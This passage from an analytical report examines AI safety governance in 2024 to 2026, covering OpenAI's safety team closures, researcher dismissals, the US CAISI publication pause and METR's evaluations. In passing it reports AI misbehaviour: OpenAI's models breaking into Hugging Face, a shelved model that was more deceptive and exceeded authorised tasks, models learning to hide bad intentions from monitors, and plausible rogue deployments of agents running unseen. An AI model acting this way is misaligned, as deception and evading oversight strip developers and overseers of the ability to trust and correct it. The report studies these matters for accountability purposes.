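| Release decisions | Authority over the launch | No, unless a law gives a government that power |
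| Monitoring | Continuous records of what the models do | In part: an outsider can audit the system but would struggle to run it |

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the testers' results and makes a recommendation about release, executives decide, and a committee of the board can overrule the executives. Closing a safety team can therefore leave the written procedure unchanged while the people who follow it get worse evidence or hear fewer objections.

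### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Computing is the company's main expense, as Lawfare points out. But the pledge was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the team's share would shrink to about 2%.

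People who supervise a smarter AI would be like weak teachers marking a strong pupil's work. In December 2023 Collin Burns and eleven colleagues at OpenAI imitated this by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, which got many of them wrong. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (m − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's score on a task, m is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and s is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. For example, if w is 60, m is 75 and s is 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. On language tasks, the team's best method brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's level. But the strong model recovered only a small part of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Most of the problem was still unsolved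 when the team closed five months later.

The Superalignment team's two leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team within days after that, so the closure can't have caused their resignations. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024) and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He also said that his team had been struggling to get computing power. The team's role had therefore probably weakened well before OpenAI dissolved it.

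More people left over the summer. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight other safety researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work from Leike. At least seven of the twelve people who wrote the weak-teacher paper were no longer at OpenAI, including two whom the company had dismissed in April over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had himself resigned from OpenAI in protest, estimated that nearly half of the staff who focused on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI has not published a count.

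Much of the team's research continued after the team broke up. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May and said his new group would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem in the GPT-4 experiment, and related ways to supervise advanced AI. Schulman also went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also kept doing alignment research. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, another of the twelve, and his colleagues showed that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to hide them.

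The field therefore replaced Superalignment's agenda within weeks, although rebuilding a team must have taken longer. OpenAI could adopt methods its competitors published, but these could not replace the safety researchers it had lost, because a researcher at Anthropic can't look at one of OpenAI's training runs and tell the people running it that something is wrong.

### Two smaller teams

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving to work independently, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they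 needed to do.

His exit led at least one close colleague, Rosie Campbell, to resign soon afterwards. She had spent almost three and a half years at the company. According to Futurism, she told colleagues that his departure had prompted her decision and that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. Because Campbell explained her reasons in writing, this link between one departure and the next is better documented than most.

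Outsiders can do much of what AGI Readiness did. Brundage later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. But an outside adviser usually learns of a plan only when the company announces it, which may be too late to change it.

OpenAI closed the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, 16 months after setting it up, and moved its work to other groups, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). The closure was probably less serious than the team's name suggests, because the team had only six or seven members and mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Its leader, Josh Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist". Outsiders can see no effect on OpenAI's models, either because others took over the work or because the team never had much influence on them.

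### The dispute over Preparedness

Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, left in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

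One advantage of this arrangement is that safety staff who work closely with the people training a model can test it earlier and may get chips more easily. But it also makes one executive responsible for both progress and caution, and she may have to trade some of one for the other.

The merger is very unlikely to have caused the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's models began that attack on 9 July, the day before Wired reported the memo, and OpenAI must have designed the test and its safeguards before then.

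The next change is disputed. OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to design ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web relaying the same account, said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

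An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web put the denial at the top of its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

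The two accounts mostly agree on who does the work but disagree on whether spreading it among subject leads means the team no longer exists.

OpenAI's case for putting a specialist in charge of each area is reasonable, because testing whether a model can help make a virus requires quite different skills from testing whether it can break into a bank. Jain can compare the specialists' results. If the same people run the same tests and pass the results to the same advisory group, little has changed beyond the organisation chart.

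Constantin argued in the original article that no single team was now looking at all the risks together. This matters most for dangers that span several subjects. A model might be fairly good at both hacking and AI research, with neither score high enough to worry the lead for that subject, and still be able to steal the computing power it needed to improve itself. Jain could notice this, but she is also responsible for all the company's other safety work. A head of Preparedness would have had fewer distractions. OpenAI had advertised that job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year and filled it two months later with Dylan Scandinaro, whom it hired from Anthropic. The reply Constantin quotes mentions Jain but nobody in charge of Preparedness.

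"Disbanded" seems too strong, since apparently the work continues and the staff remain. The change may still have weakened the role, depending on facts OpenAI has not published, including who now looks for combined dangers and how much time that person has for it.

Google, by contrast, moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, which builds its models, and into global affairs, the division that handles law and public policy. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

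Critics objected when OpenAI moved safety closer to the people who build models, and again when Google moved responsibility work further away. Both objections can be right. Staff close to the builders see more, but they have the same boss and deadlines. Staff in a policy division may be freer to object to a launch, but they hear about problems later and would answer to executives whose job includes defending the company in public. Neither reporting line shows whether anyone listens to the team's objections. As in OpenAI's case, a headcount would not show any loss, because all 90 people could keep their jobs.

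### Testing time and the shelved model

Reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI begin before the closures, which makes them weaker evidence that the closures damaged its safety work. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before the model's launch on 13 May 2024, when the Superalignment team still existed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with a new model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient.

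Superalignment did long-term research and did not run the launch tests, so its closure probably did not cause the rush in testing. Competition is a better explanation. It would have put pressure on testing schedules and could also have made executives less willing to allocate chips to research that might take years to produce results.

OpenAI also kept publishing safety reports. David Robinson, who joined the company in 2023, led the writing of the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). However, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report in April 2025 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Counting reports is also a crude measure, since a report can't show what testers would have found with another month.

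On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety teams did not simply decline. After three closures, a merger and the disputed break-up of a fourth team, the remaining safety staff could still produce results that stopped a major launch.

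The delay was only one decision, and safety may not have been the only reason for it. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model might have sold badly. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, less than three months after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The short delay ended in mid-November, when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The decision also does not settle the dispute over Preparedness, because a company can get better at catching deceptive models while getting worse at noticing dangerous skills. The Preparedness team tested what models can do, such as design a pathogen, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's failure was in how it tended to behave.

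The next day, Jasper Jackson argued in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, that the decision was good but should not have been OpenAI's to make. His point applies equally to releases that go ahead. Executives and the board can overrule Jain's staff, and outsiders usually learn about a disagreement only if someone leaks it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak said managers had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

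Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable. In their open letter of 8 October, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

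Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an evaluator. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissing them was proportionate. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two Superalignment researchers. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts.

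Losing three people is a small loss of labour for a company of OpenAI's size. The larger worry is that those who remain will lose confidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote a letter to OpenAI's internal safety bodies, saying the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Those bodies depend on staff bringing them bad news.

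METR depends on such staff too. An evaluator inside a company can ask for documents, but it often needs an employee to tell it which ones to request. If employees become more guarded, METR learns less, and so does everyone who relies on its reports. Such a cascade would be nearly impossible to observe, because nobody can count the conversations that employees decide not to have. METR did publish a critical review of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, but it covered the system as it stood in July and provides little evidence of how freely staff talk now.

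### Robinson's argument for redundancy

Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October, between the report of the dismissals and the open letter. He objected to OpenAI's general practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued in *The Atlantic* that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said it continues to improve its safety measures.

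Trial and error works badly if a single failure can do irreparable damage. Its defenders usually argue that real users find faults that no laboratory test would, and it worked tolerably well when the typical fault was a rude chatbot.

Robinson wanted frontier developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*). Engineers use "redundancy" to mean having several safeguards that can each catch what the others miss. This is close to the ecological sense, in which one species can take over another's function, except that all the safeguards are already working before anything fails.

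Suppose three checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same model is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that in one launch out of twenty, a deadline makes everyone rush and all three checks fail. The chance that all three miss a dangerous model rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 1 in 20. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared deadline, so a fourth check under the same deadline would barely help.

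These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whom safety teams report to. Several teams under one executive with one launch date provide less redundancy than their number suggests. An outside evaluator adds more if the developer doesn't also decide how many days it gets. According to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), Robinson thought that new rules alone would not fix this and that the companies' culture had to change.

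### Should safety staff leave on purpose?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, went further than Robinson. He asked everyone who works at a frontier company and puts safety first to leave. If many did, they would be deliberately removing a role from several companies at once.

Bengio argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety work inside these companies does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. Executives warn of catastrophe in speeches but continue developing AI because each believes that a competitor would otherwise win the race. He admits that motivated reasoning once kept him from taking the dangers of his own work seriously, and he asks staff to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may end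 in disaster. He argues that they could do more good at organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He is recruiting for LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra strengthens the case for staying, since somebody had to run the alignment tests and insist that the results mattered. Those who stay can also argue that the company would replace them with less cautious people.

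That could happen without changing the size of a team. In an invented example, 40 of a company's 100 safety staff would object to a risky launch. Thirty of those 40 leave, and the company hires 30 replacements, of whom only six would object. The team still has 100 people, but only 16 likely objectors. The companies where staff take Bengio's advice most seriously would lose the most objectors, and those may well be the more careful companies.

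The disagreement depends mainly on how much the objectors achieve. If executives would launch anyway, little is lost when the 30 objectors leave, and their work elsewhere is a gain. If objections sometimes stop a launch, the loss could be large, and no outside organisation could make up for it without legal power over releases.

OpenAI's losses in 2024 are only weak evidence for either side. The company did not visibly slow down after so many long-term safety staff left, which suggests that resignations alone put little pressure on it. But several of the best-known leavers went to Anthropic, another frontier developer, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if people left the frontier companies altogether.

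A public resignation can have more effect than a quiet one. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the companies were gambling with people's lives. Сизов reports that a wider debate followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for more cautious development and AI executives signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump. Coxon's resignation was probably not the only cause, since the Hugging Face breach was still in the news. Former insiders' warnings also lose value as their knowledge of the companies goes out of date.

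Some people leave a developer to check it from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Anthropic lost a researcher, but METR, which examines several frontier companies, gained his knowledge of how one works. He gave up any direct say over Anthropic's models, and METR can use his knowledge only to the extent that the companies give it access.

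## The US government's AI testing centre and the order to stop publishing

The US government also depends on AI companies for access to their models. Its main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models, some before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told it to stop publishing its results. It has since published three more assessments, all of Chinese models.

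### What the centre does, and for whom

The Biden administration set up the office in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, while Britain was setting up its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help it write guidelines and standards, but Elon Musk's companies did not, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic formally partnered with it in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they had renegotiated the terms, and Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had also signed agreements.

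CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is typical of its published work. GLM-5.2 is the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and tested the model on mathematics, science, programming and hacking. It combined the results on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

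Independent scores are useful because developers choose which results to advertise. Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own private programming tasks, which no developer could have trained a model on, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Businesses can use such reports to choose a model, and members of Congress cite them. Anthropic's researchers cited CAISI's assessment of the next Z.ai model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI also has an agreement to help evaluate models that federal agencies may buy, according to NIST. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). CAISI is a plausible keystone because it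 has many users and a small budget.

### Staff cuts, a new mission and no permanent director

Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the institute under President Biden, announced her departure in February 2025. Two weeks later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, choosing those still on probation. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Meyer judged the institute "effectively done for".

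The centre survived, though it is unclear how many people it lost. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's present mission, which is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to compare American models with foreign ones. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That last task fits badly with testing, because a published flaw in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to act.

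In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had led OpenAI's weak-teacher experiment, became director. He left after four days because the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarises. His replacement, the former Energy Department official Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director. He still held both jobs on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent leader.

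CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A change in who directs the centre's work could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry, which would be capture. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

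### The executive order and the case for secrecy

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

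Under the order, developers may give the government certain new models for review up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Semafor calls these reviews "nominally voluntary". The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* points out. The instruction is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered every report or only some.

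Trump cited "national security considerations" to justify the executive order, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), but the White House has said little about why CAISI's reports had to stop. There are some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of what an American model can break into would show criminals and foreign governments which model to misuse or steal. Publishing a test built on unfixed software flaws would expose those flaws. Developers may also show testers more if the results stay private.

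These are better reasons for hiding the tests than for hiding the scores. CAISI already publishes scores from private tests, including the one on which GLM-5.2 did badly, without publishing the questions. The case for hiding scores is strongest for unreleased models, where a competitor or a foreign government could learn from a single score how far a developer has got.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause in a letter on 26 June to the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, that CAISI had become a trusted resource for leading developers, and that its public reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

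He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". That leaves the officials who had reportedly imposed the pause to decide which findings are too dangerous to release, which is the hardest question. Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cited were of DeepSeek's models, and the reports that soon reappeared were on Chinese models.

### What CAISI has published since

| Date | Model | Testers |
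|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | CAISI |
| November 2025 (date of testing) | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI |
| *9 June 2026* | *The Journal reports the pause* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | CAISI |

CAISI had therefore resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models within six weeks of the Journal's report, if it had ever stopped. Nobody could detect a pause from the dates alone, because the eleven-week gap between the DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports was shorter than the previous one. CAISI then published three assessments in about two months, probably because Chinese companies were releasing strong models more often.

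CAISI had also withheld results before the order. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 assessment, by contrast, came out a week after the model.

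The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which was an overstatement, though closer to the truth for American models. NIST's list of the centre's news, which may be incomplete, shows no report devoted to an American model since late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That gap was already about eighteen months long when the White House intervened. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credits CAISI with more than 40 published evaluations, but NIST lists only a handful. The higher figure probably includes tests that CAISI never published.

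The pause may have stopped reports that were nearly ready. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments and why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers. Nobody can say how much the public lost until the department answers.

CAISI still publishes some results for American models, as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 report includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the code behind the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI published those figures more than five weeks after the Journal's report, so the White House can't have imposed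 complete secrecy about American models' hacking ability.

Reports on Chinese models no longer cover censorship. In 2025 CAISI warned about censorship in DeepSeek's models, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* records. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. Khanna (2026) points out that under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate.

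### Testing models and informing the public

CAISI tests models and publishes its findings, and it can keep testing even if it stops publishing. It was clearly still testing American models as of July. CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The public can't get those versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI were probably still cooperating with CAISI.

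The centre also continues to publish advice. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules. The tenth is that companies share information about incidents publicly. In November the centre released draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do something, such as making a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft.

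Testing without publishing the results is enough for some purposes, because officials who find a dangerous flaw can still warn the developer or ask it to delay a release. But hospitals and insurers can't act on results they never see, and voters can't tell whether officials ignored a bad result.

Efforts to get more information have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over their secrecy about how they test frontier models, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

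### Looking for harm further away

No measurable cascade has followed. Developers still publish their own safety reports, and there is no sign that they disclose less because CAISI discloses less. A developer could mention that CAISI tested its model and quote only the flattering results, but it could also have done that before June.

Foreign institutes could still work with CAISI, as the British one did on Kimi K3 in July. No buyer appears to have said publicly that the pause changed a purchase. State regulators have other sources of information. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models.

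This doesn't prove the pause was harmless. A business might have adopted a model in July that it would have rejected after reading an unpublished report, and neither the business nor anyone studying the pause would know. Leadership turnover, the earlier staff cuts and the move of some testing to the security agencies also happened too close together to isolate the effect of the pause.

The clearest reaction so far has been political. Besides Budd and Khanna, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company may want a stronger government tester partly because a good result from a respected tester helps it sell its models.

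### Could Britain's institute take over?

The UK AI Security Institute is the obvious substitute. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, and Just Security says it is widely considered the most capable body of its kind. Until 2026 its many publications covered only American models, so it was already publishing the kind of report that CAISI had mostly stopped producing. There is no public evidence that it did any work because of the American pause, so it has not been shown to have filled the gap.

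*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) is an example of what UK AISI and CAISI can do together. They had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

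The reports that CAISI still publishes are the easiest for others to replace, because they cover Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models that any competent institute can download and test without permission. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, six weeks after CAISI, and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

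Reports on unreleased American models are much harder to replace, because a tester needs the developer's consent and, increasingly, the US government's. The Trump administration has blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems, according to Semafor. If it applied such a ban to British testers, it would have stopped its own centre from publishing and also blocked the best substitute. The main alternatives would be a few private American evaluators such as METR, which also need developers' consent.

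## METR and the small group of private evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is probably the best-known third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews the developer's safety claims. Because METR is still operating, the closest evidence of what its loss would do is what changed when it arrived.

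### Money, methods and access

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about half a percent of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI and seven times CAISI's annual budget, though the money may have to last several years. Developers give METR free access to their models, but METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

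METR (2025) divides its work into measuring what models can do alone, testing the automated systems that watch them for misbehaviour, and assessing companies' risks. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

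p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The time-horizon estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly every task in the set, because few tasks are left to show where its success rate falls. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she did not take the specific number literally.

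METR also tests some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the AI agents working inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The four companies are unlikely to show one another their unreleased models, so only an outsider with access to all four can compare those models.

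Many people who have no contract with METR use its results. METR lists the British institute as a partner and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face breach. A House of Commons committee questioned Anthropic about a METR report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many readers of the same report moving their forecasts of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, to earlier dates.

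### What METR found in autumn 2026

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models acting on aims that nobody intended. In its review of 20 October, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. An argument based on limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

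Two days later, METR reported that a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had revealed some training runs the company was not monitoring. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs.

The largest piece of work was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

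METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. The public version of the August report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but people who had seen only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

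On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks whose answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its employees considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

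Both kinds of new task take a lot of human work. Somebody has to spend days or weeks doing a long task to establish how long it takes, and experts have to mark the open-ended ones by hand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR already measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. METR could therefore become less useful without losing any staff or money, just as the pocket mouse in Arizona stopped filling the kangaroo rats' role although it was still there.

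### Why an arrival is weaker evidence than a loss

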